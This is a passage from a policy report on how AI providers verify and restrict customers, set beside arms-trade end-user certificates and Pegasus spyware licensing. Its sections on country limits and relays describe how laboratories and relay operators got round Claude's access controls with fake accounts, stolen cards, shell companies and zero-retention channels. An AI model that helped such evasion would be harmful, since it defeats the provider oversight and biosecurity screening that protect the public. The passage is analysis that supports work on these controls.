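Zero retention hinders a provider more in detecting influence operations than in detecting misuse that a single request can reveal. One request for help with a dangerous virus can be alarming enough for a filter to stop it. A request for sixty posts about a hospital is not alarming by itself, and only the account's earlier activity could make it look suspicious.

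Anthropic found a platform that used zero retention to hide content. It served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not sell, and it disguised their location by routing their traffic through machines in the United States. Anthropic investigated after one of its filters blocked a request in May 2026 for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The platform's developers had also used Claude outside the zero-retention channel, through unofficial resellers and fake accounts, where they referred to academic researchers as their customers. Much of what Anthropic knows about the platform probably comes from that outside use, and it would have had much less to read if the developers had kept all their work inside the channel.

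For advanced biology, Anthropic concluded that safe access requires some data retention, along with evidence about the customer's account and institution. Any single request contains fewer clues to an influence operation, so the argument for keeping records is at least as strong there. The argument against it is that storing all confidential briefs makes the provider a target for anyone who wants to read them.

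Software that customers install on their own machines is even harder for providers to monitor. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid customers to modify, redistribute or sublicense such software, and require them to delete it when the contract ends. The usual limits on use still apply, but OpenAI would learn of a breach only if the software sent usage data back or someone reported the customer.

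### What resellers promise

Anthropic forbids customers to resell its services without its express approval, but lets them build Claude into products for their own customers. OpenAI's rules are much the same. A customer of either company can sell a writing tool that uses its model, but not a login.

An approved reseller may simply handle the sale, without hiding the buyer from the provider. Carahsoft sells software to US government agencies, and a version of OpenAI's agreement sold through it has a federal approval dated 30 April 2026. The government agency can pay Carahsoft, but its contract is with OpenAI, which must also receive the email address of an authorised purchaser. Anthropic's terms apply to Carahsoft's buyers in a similar way, and bind buyers and their users to Anthropic's usage policy and country limits.

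OpenAI's standard agreement lets it suspend a customer for breaking its policies, but the federal version allows suspension only when the law requires it or when it is needed to prevent or end a "security emergency", a broad term that includes a credible risk of harm. The suspension may last only as long as necessary, and OpenAI must keep performing the contract during a dispute over an alleged breach. This makes a US government body that buys openly harder to cut off than an advertising agency that might be working for one.

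App companies and other intermediaries take on duties for their users. Anthropic's customers must defend the company against third-party claims that arise from their users' breaches, and Anthropic may suspend a customer because of what one user does. These terms give app companies a financial reason to watch their users. Platforms also pass on providers' rules. Databricks, a data platform, reproduces OpenAI's usage policy in its product documentation.

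True flow-down clauses, which require customers to bind their own end users, are rarer. Under its general API terms, OpenAI makes the customer "ensure" that end users follow the technical documentation, but leaves the method to the customer. It is more exact about a tool that creates synthetic voices. Under its November 2026 terms, customers must disclose that the speech is AI-generated and "must require End Users to comply" with the same rule. That disclosure would still not tell a listener who paid for the speech.

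Neither company's standard terms require an app company to find out or record whom its subscribers work for. Even a strict flow-down clause would cover the agency but not its clients if it applied only to users.

### How well do the country limits hold?

The best public evidence comes from a different kind of abuse, unauthorised distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and it is standard practice when the stronger model's owner agrees. Since February 2026, Anthropic has detected unauthorised campaigns against Claude by seven laboratories in China, a country it does not serve.

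| Laboratory | Fake accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Period for the exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

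Some of the account figures cover shorter periods than the exchange figures beside them. All the figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its model, and they leave out anything it failed to detect. Even allowing generously for these problems, the limits did not keep out an organisation willing to pay for a way round them.

The laboratories mostly used relays, known as transfer stations, which forward requests from people the provider would refuse. The relays open accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some accounts in that second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic could not assume that each account served only one customer.

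The ownership limit also failed to stop MiniMax, another Chinese laboratory. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own relay through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The relay offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Checking a company's shareholders works only if the company has declared its true owner, which a shell company is set up to avoid.

Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. This suggests that vetting individual customers works better than excluding countries, but the evidence is weak because the laboratories attempting distillation may have targeted whichever models were easiest to reach. Individual vetting is also a poor model for agencies, because a provider can vet a short list of customers for its most dangerous system but not every marketing firm that wants help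 with captions.

The limits would probably work less well against a state's content agency than against a laboratory, because millions of exchanges a day attract attention and a propaganda contract may need only a few hundred requests. A small customer also does not have to build its own network, since relays sell access to individual customers. Anthropic found that one account, opened with a randomly generated email address, was a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had Claude draft a whole grant application on pox viruses in about an hour.

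Relays carry a risk for a secretive client because the operator can read everything that passes through. SenseTime, also a Chinese laboratory, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from the intermediaries that had carried the conversations. A ministry's brief could be sold in the same way.

Published enforcement has targeted unauthorised relays. Anthropic now tries to trace relay accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all the accounts together, and it works with partners to take down the networks. After the chikungunya investigation, it banned every associated account. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was developing the platform from consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero retention. Anthropic does not name those partners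 or mention any penalty for them, and its report describes no action against an approved reseller.

The checks fail altogether when an API key is stolen, because the key belongs to a real company that may have passed every test of identity, country and ownership. An extortion group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the account was in a victim's name.

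## How does end-user certification work in the arms trade, and how is it evaded?

Arms exporters have long had to deal with firms that may be buying for somebody else, as model providers now do with agencies. Before an exporting state lets weapons leave, it asks the buyer's side to declare in writing who will receive them, and its officials should then check whether the declaration is true. Many recorded diversions succeeded because officials accepted the declaration without checking it.

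### A sale from order to inspection

When an army wants to buy rifles from a foreign manufacturer, its defence ministry issues an end-user certificate, which the manufacturer attaches to its application for an export licence. Most licensing offices rely on a document drawn up by the buyer's government, but Sweden prints its own form on banknote paper to make forgery harder. *End-User Certificates* (Bromley and Griffiths 2010), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), adds that the signed copy goes to the Swedish licensing office through Sweden's embassy in the buyer's country.

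The licensing office then authenticates the certificate by checking that it is genuine, for example by confirming the signature and stamp. It must separately verify that the contents are true, because a real minister can sign a false certificate. Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, a paper published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and two partners, recommend comparing the certificate with sanctions lists, information from other governments and public sources. The exporting state's embassy can also question the ministry directly.

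Officials use the answers to help assess the risk of diversion. They also consider whether the brokers and transport firms have a clean record, whether the army can guard its stores, and whether the government might hand the rifles to an ally. Small Arms Survey's *Who's Buying?*, a 2008 study of ten leading exporters, lists warning signs that American officials look for, including unfamiliar foreign parties, unusual routes, and weapons that the buyer's forces are not known to use. If the risk seems acceptable, the office grants a licence, sometimes with conditions. Traffickers concentrate on this decision because a shipment with a licence usually gets past customs easily.

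After the rifles are shipped, the exporting state may ask for a delivery verification certificate, in which the buyer's customs service confirms that they arrived. In 2008 Belgium and Italy required one for all small arms exports, while other exporters asked for it case by case. This certificate doesn't show what the army does with the rifles later. To find that out, the exporting state needs a post-shipment control, such as a visit by its own officials to check whether the rifles are still in the army's stores. Visits require the buyer's consent. In 2008 only a few exporting countries used the end-user certificate to obtain that consent in advance, although provisions for cooperation after delivery have become more common since.

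A buyer that breaks its undertakings seldom faces legal consequences. The Small Arms Survey found that most undertakings amount to a "declaration of honour", and that the exporter often has no legal remedy unless the sales contract repeats them. The exporting state's main sanction is to refuse the next licence. For military weapons, Germany's guidelines bar new exports to a state that has broken an undertaking until the risk of diversion has gone.

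### What a certificate should contain

Three international bodies have published lists of what a government's certificate should include: the European Union, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their arms export controls. Bromley and Griffiths compared the lists as they stood in 2010.

| Element | Status in the guidelines | What an official can do with it |
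|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses of exporter and end user | Essential | Contact both, and stop other exporters from using the same paper |
| Country of final destination | Essential | Compare it with the transport route |
| Type of goods, and quantity or value | Essential | Compare them with the shipment and the army's known equipment |
| Date of issue, signatory's name and position | Essential | Ask the ministry whether that person signed |
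| Intended use, and a promise to keep to it | Essential | Object if the buyer changes the use |
| Contract number | Essential for the OSCE only | Tie the certificate to one sale |
| Limit on re-export | Optional | Insist that the buyer ask before passing weapons on |
| Brokers and other intermediaries | Optional | Look up their records |
| Promise to confirm delivery | Optional | Ask for proof of arrival |
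| Consent to on-site checks | Optional, Wassenaar only | Send inspectors |

The optional elements would help most in finding a hidden recipient. Most leading exporters did limit re-export. The strictest limit is a complete ban, but more often the buyer must first get the exporting state's consent. The loosest limits only require the buyer to notify that state.

Many real certificates lack even the essential elements. Conflict Armament Research, which documents weapons in war zones and traces them through the supply chain, examined 75 end-user documents that 15 countries had sent in reply to its tracing requests. Domit and colleagues report that only 35 clearly named the exporting company, and nearly half of the certificates had no unique reference number. Some described the end user only as "government". One authority issued two documents with the same number five years apart.

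All 75 documents related to weapons that were later diverted, so they do not show how common these faults are in ordinary sales. Almost all of them contained a promise against re-export, so such a promise is not enough by itself to prevent diversion. The promise appeared in 19 different wordings, which left room for disputes about what it covered.

### Government certificates and company statements

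When the buyer is a private firm, such as a gun dealer, the firm itself signs the declaration, called an end-user statement, which binds only the firm. Under good practice, the firm's government certifies the statement, but governments do not always do so. The government may also issue an import certificate. In the common international version, the government confirms that it knows of the purchase and does not object, but makes no promise about where the weapons go next.

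Two deals in Bosnia in 2005 show how unreliable such papers can be. In one, an exporter obtained permission with a private end-user statement and a Swiss import certificate that covered 30,000 assault rifles and 59 million rounds of ammunition. According to Bromley and Griffiths, 4,272 of the rifles went to Switzerland and 11,960 went to Iraqi government forces. Swiss rules required the importer to report an unused or partly used certificate before it expired. The broker cancelled the certificate only after all the shipments to Iraq were complete, and the Swiss authorities learned of the cancellation after the deadline. The broker maintains that someone else used the papers without his knowledge.

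In the other deal, British import licences and a private statement supported the transfer of more than 100,000 rifles and heavier weapons to the UK. At least one shipment went to Iraq. British customs officers could check only the documents when they knew the importer well. Bromley and Griffiths conclude that, without close oversight, this kind of documentation depends on the companies' honesty.

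The international guidelines mostly cover certificates signed by governments, and in 2010 there were no agreed standards for import licences or import certificates, even within the EU.

### The broker's place in the chain

A broker brings buyer and seller together and may also arrange financing and transport, often without owning the weapons. Much of the legal trade in small arms depends on brokers. They resemble content agencies in that the exporting state may deal mainly with the broker and know the final customer only through documents the broker supplies.

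If a certificate does not name an exporter, a dishonest broker can submit it in several countries and buy several consignments with it. If it does not name a broker, anyone who obtains a copy can use it. Bromley and Griffiths describe a case in which a certificate that appeared to come from Tanzania named one intermediary, but a different one presented it with the licence application. The exporting state's law did not forbid this.

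A broker's name can also be missing because someone has removed it. In 2016 Conflict Armament Research found that a European state had approved an ammunition export based on a certificate with the brokering firm's name blacked out. The ammunition later turned up with an armed group in South Kordofan, Sudan. The licensing office could have withheld approval until it had the name, but the guidelines differ on whether a certificate must name intermediaries.

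### Forged, bought and broken certificates

Forgers can copy details from a genuine certificate. In 2006 UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Côte d'Ivoire obtained a certificate for 450,000 rounds of ammunition and 200 rockets, apparently signed by Burkina Faso's security minister. It had the same date and reference number as a real certificate. The form named a Ukrainian broker with close links to an unlicensed Hungarian firm and a Seychelles company that had been struck off the register. The broker's supposed director was a retired air force officer whose identity someone seems to have stolen. Burkina Faso confirmed that the certificate was false, and the experts could not identify the real end user.

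Cruder forgeries have also worked. A Polish licensing officer approved a sale based on a certificate from the People's Democratic Republic of Yemen two years after that state ceased to exist, and the weapons went to Croatia.

A trafficker can also buy a genuine certificate from a corrupt official. The Small Arms Survey distinguishes between officials who only sell the certificate and officials who will also vouch for it. In 2003, a blank certificate with an authorised signature on the letterhead of Rwanda's defence ministry cost $200. The trafficker could fill in the date, supplier and description of the weapons, and use copies for further orders. A certificate from an official in Chad cost $2,000. Neither official would have confirmed the sale if an exporting state had telephoned.

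Officials willing to lie about a certificate over the telephone charge more, sometimes a percentage of the deal. In 1992, the head of procurement for Latvia's armed forces signed papers that named the Latvian military as the recipient of a Polish arms shipment. UN investigators reported that he was paid in weapons. According to Small Arms Survey's *Deadly Deception*, the ship unloaded his share, 300 rifles and 250,000 rounds, in Latvia and took the rest to Somalia.

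An authentic certificate can mislead even an exporter that checks it, if the official who signed it is involved in the diversion. In July 2000 Ukraine approved the export of 113 tons of ammunition to Côte d'Ivoire on a certificate signed by the head of state, General Robert Gueï. Ukraine said that it had taken steps to authenticate the certificate and had sent a representative on the flight. Human Rights Watch's *No Questions Asked* (2001) reports that most of the cargo nevertheless went on to Liberia in another plane, under a scheme that involved Gueï, the person with the most authority to confirm the certificate's contents.

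Weapons can be diverted even if everything in the end-user certificate is true, because a government can take delivery, use the weapons and later pass them on in breach of its promise. In 2015 Czechia exported seven attack helicopters to the United Arab Emirates under a licence that prohibited retransfer. UN experts later obtained a contract from early 2017 under which the Libyan National Army, which controlled eastern Libya, was acquiring eleven helicopters, seven of them with the same serial numbers as the Czech ones. Libya was under a UN arms embargo at the time.

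Such transfers can happen quickly. Bulgaria exported an anti-tank missile to the United States on 12 December 2015, with a certificate naming the United States as the end user. Conflict Armament Research found the missile's launch tube in Ramadi, Iraq, on 18 February 2016. It concluded that the United States, Saudi Arabia and others had supplied imported weapons, seemingly to Syrian opposition groups, without the original exporters' permission. It also concluded that Islamic State had then captured or otherwise obtained some of them.

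### Pecos and the arms embargo on Liberia

Many of these schemes use front companies because somebody has to submit the false certificate, and a registered company looks more credible than an individual. The best-documented example is Pecos, a Guinean company at the centre of illegal arms sales to Liberia, which had been under a UN arms embargo since 1992. A panel of experts investigated breaches of the embargo for the Security Council in 2001. The Slovak Spectator (2001) reported that the panel's five members visited 37 countries in about six months and supported their case studies with contracts, flight plans, pilots' logbooks and bank records.

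Pecos was a real company, founded in Guinea in 1997 with a Guinean manager, and it presented itself as a buyer for Guinea's defence ministry. The panel concluded that it was a front set up by a Slovak arms dealer, Peter Jusko, to succeed a company that police investigations had forced to cut back its activities. Jusko denied wrongdoing and said a Russian partner had run a "shadow Pecos" without his knowledge. Pecos supplied forged Guinean certificates to Viktor Bout's arms trafficking network, and traffickers used them in several exporting countries.

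Human Rights Watch's *Illegal Dealings* describes one of these deals, in which Kyrgyzstan arranged to sell two attack helicopters to Pecos. Pecos provided a forged certificate showing Guinea's government as the purchaser. The helicopters then went to Slovakia, where a state-owned company repaired them. The Kyrgyz military attaché in Moscow had signed the repair contract in June 2000, claiming to act for his government. The government later said that it knew nothing about the contract and had already sold the helicopters.

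Sending the helicopters for repair avoided the certificate system because Slovak law exempted repairs from arms licensing. Nobody needed a certificate to bring them in or take them out, and no licensing official checked their destination. The attaché also had introductions from Slovak military officials, which the repair company considered sufficient.

A cargo plane collected the first helicopter on 2 August 2000. The panel could not establish where the helicopter ended up but strongly suspected Liberia. The same plane returned for the second in February 2001. By then, foreign intelligence had apparently warned the Slovak government, and customs officers seized the helicopter at the airport. The pilot had declared that he was taking it to Kyrgyzstan.

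Jusko then tried to claim the seized helicopter with a certificate from Guinea. The repair company turned him away because it wanted proof that Pecos was the owner. In August 2001 he returned with Namibia's military attaché in Berlin and a different certificate, which named Namibia as the owner and misspelled Pecos as "Pacos". The repair company accepted this certificate without further checks and applied for an export licence. Both certificates were for the same helicopter, so comparing them would have been enough to raise suspicion.

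Pecos also obtained weapons that another country had already imported. Uganda bought sub-machine guns from Slovakia (Human Rights Watch calls them AK-47s), found that they did not meet the specification, and asked its broker to send them back. The broker sold them to Pecos instead. In November 2000 a plane flew 1,000 of them to Liberia's capital, Monrovia. Three days later the plane returned to Uganda for another 1,250. The Ugandan government had heard about the side deal and noticed that the flight plan for a cargo supposedly bound for Guinea was to Liberia, so it impounded the plane.

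The Small Arms Survey points out that regular inspections by Slovakia would not have prevented the Ugandan diversion. A rule requiring notice of re-exports would not have helped much either, since Uganda believed it was returning the guns to their maker. The shipping documents were more useful than the original certificate because they contained the contradiction that exposed the traffickers.

The practice continued after the panel's report. Between June and August 2002, six flights carried more than 200 tons of Yugoslav weapons to Liberia. UN News (2002) reports that the cargo papers showed weapons going to Nigeria, while flight requests for the same aircraft showed mining equipment going to Liberia. The false Nigerian certificates belonged to a company that did not exist. Arms Control Association's *UN Says Liberia Illegally Importing Arms* reports that Temex, the Yugoslav seller, said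 it considered the deals legal.

Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine also denied responsibility for embargo breaches on the grounds that they had exported the weapons legally. A certificate therefore offers some protection to exporters who prefer not to ask questions, because they can present it as evidence of good faith if the weapons are diverted. Human Rights Watch considered this a serious weakness in central and eastern Europe, where governments wanted the sales and the hard currency.

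### Towards the Arms Trade Treaty

The Liberian cases prompted proposals for a single international form. In 2002 the UN experts wanted a standard certificate with brokers' names and contact details. A proposal for a UN expert group on certificates failed to win consensus in 2006. When the Security Council debated standard forms again in 2008, the United States warned that illicit brokers could forge those too, and argued for inspections before and after shipment.

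The Arms Trade Treaty, which opened for signature in 2013, deals with diversion mainly in Article 11, which requires every state party involved in a transfer to take measures to prevent it. An exporting state must assess the risk of diversion before it approves a sale. If the risk is high, it may ask for more certificates or assurances, among other safeguards. Importing states must cooperate by supplying information. States have added voluntary guidance on what certificates should contain, but there is still no common template.

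Domit and colleagues examined the 70 public reports in which states described how they implement the treaty. At least 61 states said they used end-user documents, and 50 said they examined the parties to a proposed transfer. Only 18 exporting states explicitly reported keeping records of the documents they received, though about 20 more seemed to. Such records would let an office notice that two certificates had the same number. These figures are self-reported, and another 23 states did not make their reports public.

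Domit and colleagues suggest a template that states could adopt voluntarily and a confidential list of the officials who may sign certificates. The list would make forgeries easier to spot, because a licensing office could look up the signatory. It would not catch certificates signed by officials like the Latvian procurement chief, who held the right post and would have been on the list.

### Inspection after delivery

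In 2008 only two of the ten leading exporters reported monitoring small arms after delivery. Britain did so selectively, through its embassies. It checked, for example, whether India was keeping its agreement not to use British equipment in Kashmir. The United States was the only one of the ten to report physical inspections of a buyer's stores.

The strictest American inspections cover portable anti-aircraft missiles. A US official and the buyer must verify the missiles by serial number within 30 days of delivery, and American officials then physically inspect them every year. The buyer also keeps monthly inventory records. Inspectors can do this because a missile, unlike spyware or a cloud account, has a serial number and is either in storage or not.

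The US State Department checks some commercial arms exports through Blue Lantern, a programme it runs through its embassies. Officials can check a buyer before granting a licence or after delivery. In the 2006 fiscal year they began 613 checks, slightly under 1 per cent of all licence applications and similar requests. Of the 489 cases they closed, 94 (19 per cent) had an "unfavourable" result.

That percentage is not a diversion rate, because the cases checked are much more suspicious than the average export. American officials screen applications for signs of risk, and they may start a check after delivery because they have received information about the buyer. An unfavourable check before licensing may also mean that officials stopped a bad sale before any weapons left. If the 94 cases were the only problems among that year's requests, the share would be about 0.15 per cent, but nobody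 had checked the other 99 per cent. Nearly one check in five found something wrong, which suggests that officials were choosing their cases reasonably well.

Switzerland began systematic on-site checks in 2013 after a buyer's promise not to re-export had failed. In 2003 it had exported more than 225,000 grenades to the buyer, a Middle Eastern country. The next year that country gave some of them to another government, which lost them, and Swiss grenades later appeared in Syria. The form the buyer signed had not made clear whether a gift counted as re-export. Switzerland rewrote the form in 2012 to cover gifts and asked higher-risk buyers to accept inspections. Swiss officials now try to find every item and compare its serial number with the delivery list.

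Domit and colleagues call Switzerland the first European country to adopt post-shipment measures. Liechtenstein has also reported on-site inspections, and Germany announced that it would introduce them. In April 2025 EU governments agreed to explore joint monitoring of end users.

### Which step matters most?

The most useful check depends on how the trafficker got hold of the certificate.

| Method of evasion | Asking the named government before licensing | Proof of delivery | Inspection months later |
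|---|---|---|---|
| Forged certificate | Catches it | May show that the weapons never arrived | Shows that they are missing |
| Genuine certificate, official will not vouch for it | Catches it | May show that the weapons never arrived | Shows that they are missing |
| Genuine certificate, official will vouch for it | Misses it if only that official answers | Misses it if the official's allies confirm delivery | Shows that they are missing, if inspectors get in |
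| Re-export after genuine delivery | Usually misses it | Misses it | Shows it after the event |

The Small Arms Survey would focus mostly on licensing, because the exporting state still holds the weapons then and can refuse to send them. It considers a telephone call enough to expose any forged certificate, or a genuine one if the person who sold it will not vouch for it. It also regards later checks as indispensable, because a state that never makes them will probably miss a diversion and may keep approving exports to the same buyer. It recommends inspecting a selection of exports based on risk.

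Bromley and Griffiths at SIPRI also emphasise the licensing stage, and consider careful examination of the documents one of the most effective ways to assess the risk of diversion. They want importing states to issue more detailed certificates, so that licensing officials have more information to check. They accept that a certificate can contain every recommended element and still accompany an illegal transfer.

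UNIDIR's *Strengthening End Use/r Control Systems to Prevent Arms Diversion* (2017) gives more weight to what happens after delivery, treating cooperation at that stage as one of four parts of an effective system, alongside the documents and the duties of the importing and exporting states. Domit and colleagues argue that an official stamp and a senior official's promise are not enough without further checks. Their cases support this, since several involve governments that received the weapons lawfully and then gave them away.

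Exporting states should first ask the government named on an end-user certificate to confirm it before they license the sale, because this takes little effort and can stop the weapons from leaving. Inspection after delivery takes more work and usually comes too late for the shipment concerned, but it is one of the few ways to discover that the government itself has broken its word. In 2008 the Small Arms Survey could not establish whether the leading exporters routinely made even a telephone call to check, and in 2025 Domit and colleagues still listed failure to verify documents among the main weaknesses that lead to diversion.

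## Has end-user certification worked for software and remote services?

Inspectors cannot count software or rented computing power as they can weapons, but the seller often stays connected to the buyer after the sale and can cut the buyer off, which arms exporters usually cannot do. The closest test of end-use promises under these conditions is commercial spyware, which firms sell to states under export licences.

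### Israel's declaration for cyber tools

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that lets its operator read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. Israel licenses exports of such tools much as it licenses arms exports, and in December 2021 its defence ministry published a new declaration for buyers of cyber and intelligence systems. According to the ministry's statement in Israel Defense's *Israel tightens cyber export supervision, ahead of US Summit for Democracy*, only governments may buy these systems, and they must sign the declaration before the ministry will license the export.

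The buyer promises to use the system only to investigate and prevent terrorism and serious crime. Israel Hayom's *Israel seeks to further tighten guidelines on cyber tech exports* (2021) reports that serious crimes are those that warrant at least six years in prison. The buyer may not target people for their political affiliation or break its own privacy laws. The ministry added to the template that criticising the state is not in itself terrorism, according to Janes' *Israel tightens regulations around cyber exports*. A buyer in breach risks having its system limited or disconnected, according to AP's *Fearing misuse, Israel tightens supervision of cyber exports*.

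That is a stronger sanction than most arms exporters have, since an exporter cannot disable a rifle after delivering it. But the limits on use are weaker than they look, because several depend on the buyer's own law. A government can write permissive privacy laws, or attach a seven-year sentence to a vague offence such as "extremism". The protection for critics partly addresses this, but only if someone outside the buying government knows whom that government is targeting.

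The ministry also shortened the list of states that could buy at all. The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry to tighten regulation on cyber exports* reports that news of a drastic cut had leaked less than two weeks earlier. Limiting who can buy is a cruder control than requiring a declaration, but it does not depend on the buyer's honesty.

### What NSO said it could see and switch off

NSO Group has long said that only its clients operate Pegasus and that its staff cannot see the intelligence those clients collect. Its spokesperson Gil Lanier repeated this in 2024 (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The company also says that its contracts restrict Pegasus to fighting crime and terrorism, that it investigates reports of misuse, and that it has suspended or terminated customers' use.

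NSO reported suspending or terminating six government customers in 2022 and 2023, at a cost of $57 million in revenue, according to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, a TechCrunch article from January 2026. In 2024 it opened three investigations. It cut off one customer and required another to accept human rights training, answer more questions about its use of the system and let NSO monitor its activities. It gave no details of the third case. NSO also said it had turned down more than $20 million of new business that year over human rights concerns. It named none of the customers, so outsiders cannot check whether it caught the worst offenders.

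Court documents unsealed in November 2024 put the number of customers NSO had cut off for abuse at ten, according to a headline listed in Access Now's *NSO Group*. That total probably overlaps with the company's annual figures, but it is still good evidence that NSO could switch customers off, because the company had no obvious reason to admit in court to abuses that had not happened.

How much NSO can see is still in dispute. WhatsApp, the messaging service, argued in its lawsuit against NSO that the company itself operated the spyware. Amnesty International, which analysed internal NSO documents, told Starks that NSO runs the infrastructure that delivers and relays the spyware and monitors customers' systems. On 2 December 2026 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, went further, saying that NSO "had full access" to what the previous Polish government had collected. Tusk was a target of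 that surveillance and is a rival of the people who ordered it, so his claim needs independent support. Amnesty's account is more specific, but monitoring a system's health does not necessarily involve reading intercepted messages.

NSO's monitoring of its 2024 customer shows that it could watch customers more closely when it chose to. It had reasons not to do so routinely, since a seller that reads its customers' intercepts learns state secrets and can no longer claim that it did not know how its product was used. Model providers are less able to make that claim about direct customers, because they already process those customers' prompts and search them for abuse.

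Political pressure can also reverse a decision to switch off a system, even when the shutdown works technically. Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in The New York Times in 2022 that Israel's defence ministry had declined to renew Saudi Arabia's Pegasus licence because of abuses, and that the Saudi system soon failed without NSO's maintenance. By their account, the Saudi crown prince telephoned Israel's prime minister, and the ministry then quickly told NSO to restore the service.

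### What customers did with Pegasus

The Polish surveillance is unusual because a later government opened the files. Prosecutors announced charges against nine people in December 2026. The justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, says that the former national prosecutor requested Pegasus surveillance of Roman Giertych, a lawyer and politician, and received weekly reports on his private and legally privileged conversations. The courts have yet to test these allegations. If they are true, the official who should have restrained the surveillance requested it. But the best-known Polish hacks date from 2019, so they do not show how well the 2021 declaration works.

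Serbia is a better test because the hacking there continued after the declaration. According to The Record, Amnesty found in February 2025 that someone had used Pegasus against two Serbian journalists. It was the third time in two years that Amnesty had documented such targeting of Serbian civil society. In December 2025 and January 2026, an attack through Apple's iMessage infected the iPhone of a student movement member (The Hacker News, *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone*, 2026). The SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, called the wider campaign the country's largest wave of spyware surveillance yet (Starks, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*, 2026).

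Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that examines phones for spyware, worked with SHARE on a further case. Its *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students, was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. The declaration is supposed to protect people like him. Outsiders cannot tell whether the operator had signed it, because NSO says legal and contractual limits restrict what it can say about which agencies hold licences.

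Investigators have found other targets who are hard to explain as suspected terrorists or criminals. They include 11 US State Department employees, and the news that they had been hacked came out days before Israel announced the new declaration. *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* (Popa, 2026) describes how a member of the European Parliament's spyware committee was hacked while the committee was investigating Pegasus.

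### What courts and governments did to the company

The US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, which restricts sales of American technology to the company. The listing penalized the seller but did not directly penalize any state that misused Pegasus.

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. In December 2024 a federal judge in California found NSO liable for violating American hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded about $168 million in damages in May 2025. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. According to a headline listed in ThreatCluster's *NSO Group*, WhatsApp has since asked the court to hold NSO in contempt after new attacks.

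WhatsApp won its case against NSO without needing an end-use declaration, because NSO's software had passed through WhatsApp's servers, where WhatsApp could collect evidence, and because NSO had accepted WhatsApp's terms. Individual targets have found it harder to sue. Hanan Elatr, the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, alleged that she was targeted with Pegasus before his death. American courts dismissed her case for lack of jurisdiction, and she lost her appeal in May 2025, according to Citizen Lab's *Spyware Litigation Tracker*.

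NSO is still in business. American investors bought it in October 2025, and it has since been trying to enter the US market. In its latest transparency report, NSO presents itself as a source of practical experience with safeguards, but The Record found that the report contained no commitments to reform. Israel has not announced that it revoked NSO's licences over the Serbian cases or any of the others.

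Identifying the customer worked best of the system's three parts. Israel and NSO knew which government was buying, and in most documented cases that government was probably also the user. The limits on use were reasonably clear after 2021, but the buyer decided whether each target met them. The checks afterwards were weakest. Most of what the public knows about how the spyware was used came from forensic work on victims' phones, WhatsApp's own records and, in Poland, a change of government.

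An AI provider that sells to a content agency can often see how its service is used without knowing the end client, whereas NSO knew its client but said it could not see the use. An end-user declaration made for an export licence does not help a provider that never sees it. If S2T, the seller of intelligence tools that used Claude, exported from Israel under licence, the defence ministry might hold a signed form naming the Gulf customer, but Anthropic, which had only the operator's account, would not have seen it.

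### Why remote access escaped export control

For years, American export law did not cover remote services. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. It took a similar view of foreigners using software on American servers, as long as they could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this history.

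A customer who sends prompts to a model and gets text back is in much the same position as that foreigner. On that reasoning, the provider exports nothing and needs no licence, so no licensing office asks for an end-user certificate. American officials have since tried several ways to close this gap for computing power, which matters more to them than text.

### The January 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. They would have to collect each customer's name, address, payment source, contact details and internet addresses, and verify the identity of foreign customers. For businesses, they would also have to identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the firm or own at least a quarter of it. The companies would have to certify their procedures to the department every year and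 make their foreign resellers run the same checks. Separately, they would have to report any foreign customer whose purchase could train a large AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity.

The proposal had not become a binding rule by mid-2025, and it is unclear whether the department still intends to finish it. The AI reporting duty has the weakest legal basis, because President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. The identity checks are based on a 2021 order that did not depend on the revoked one.

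If the proposal had taken effect, it would have covered a reseller's customers, but not the clients of an ordinary customer. Harbour Lane, the invented agency, would have given its directors' names and its bank, and nobody would have asked about the consultancy. The proposal might not have applied to Harbour Lane's account with a model provider at all, since the department was mainly concerned with services on which customers run software of their choice.

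### The November 2026 rule

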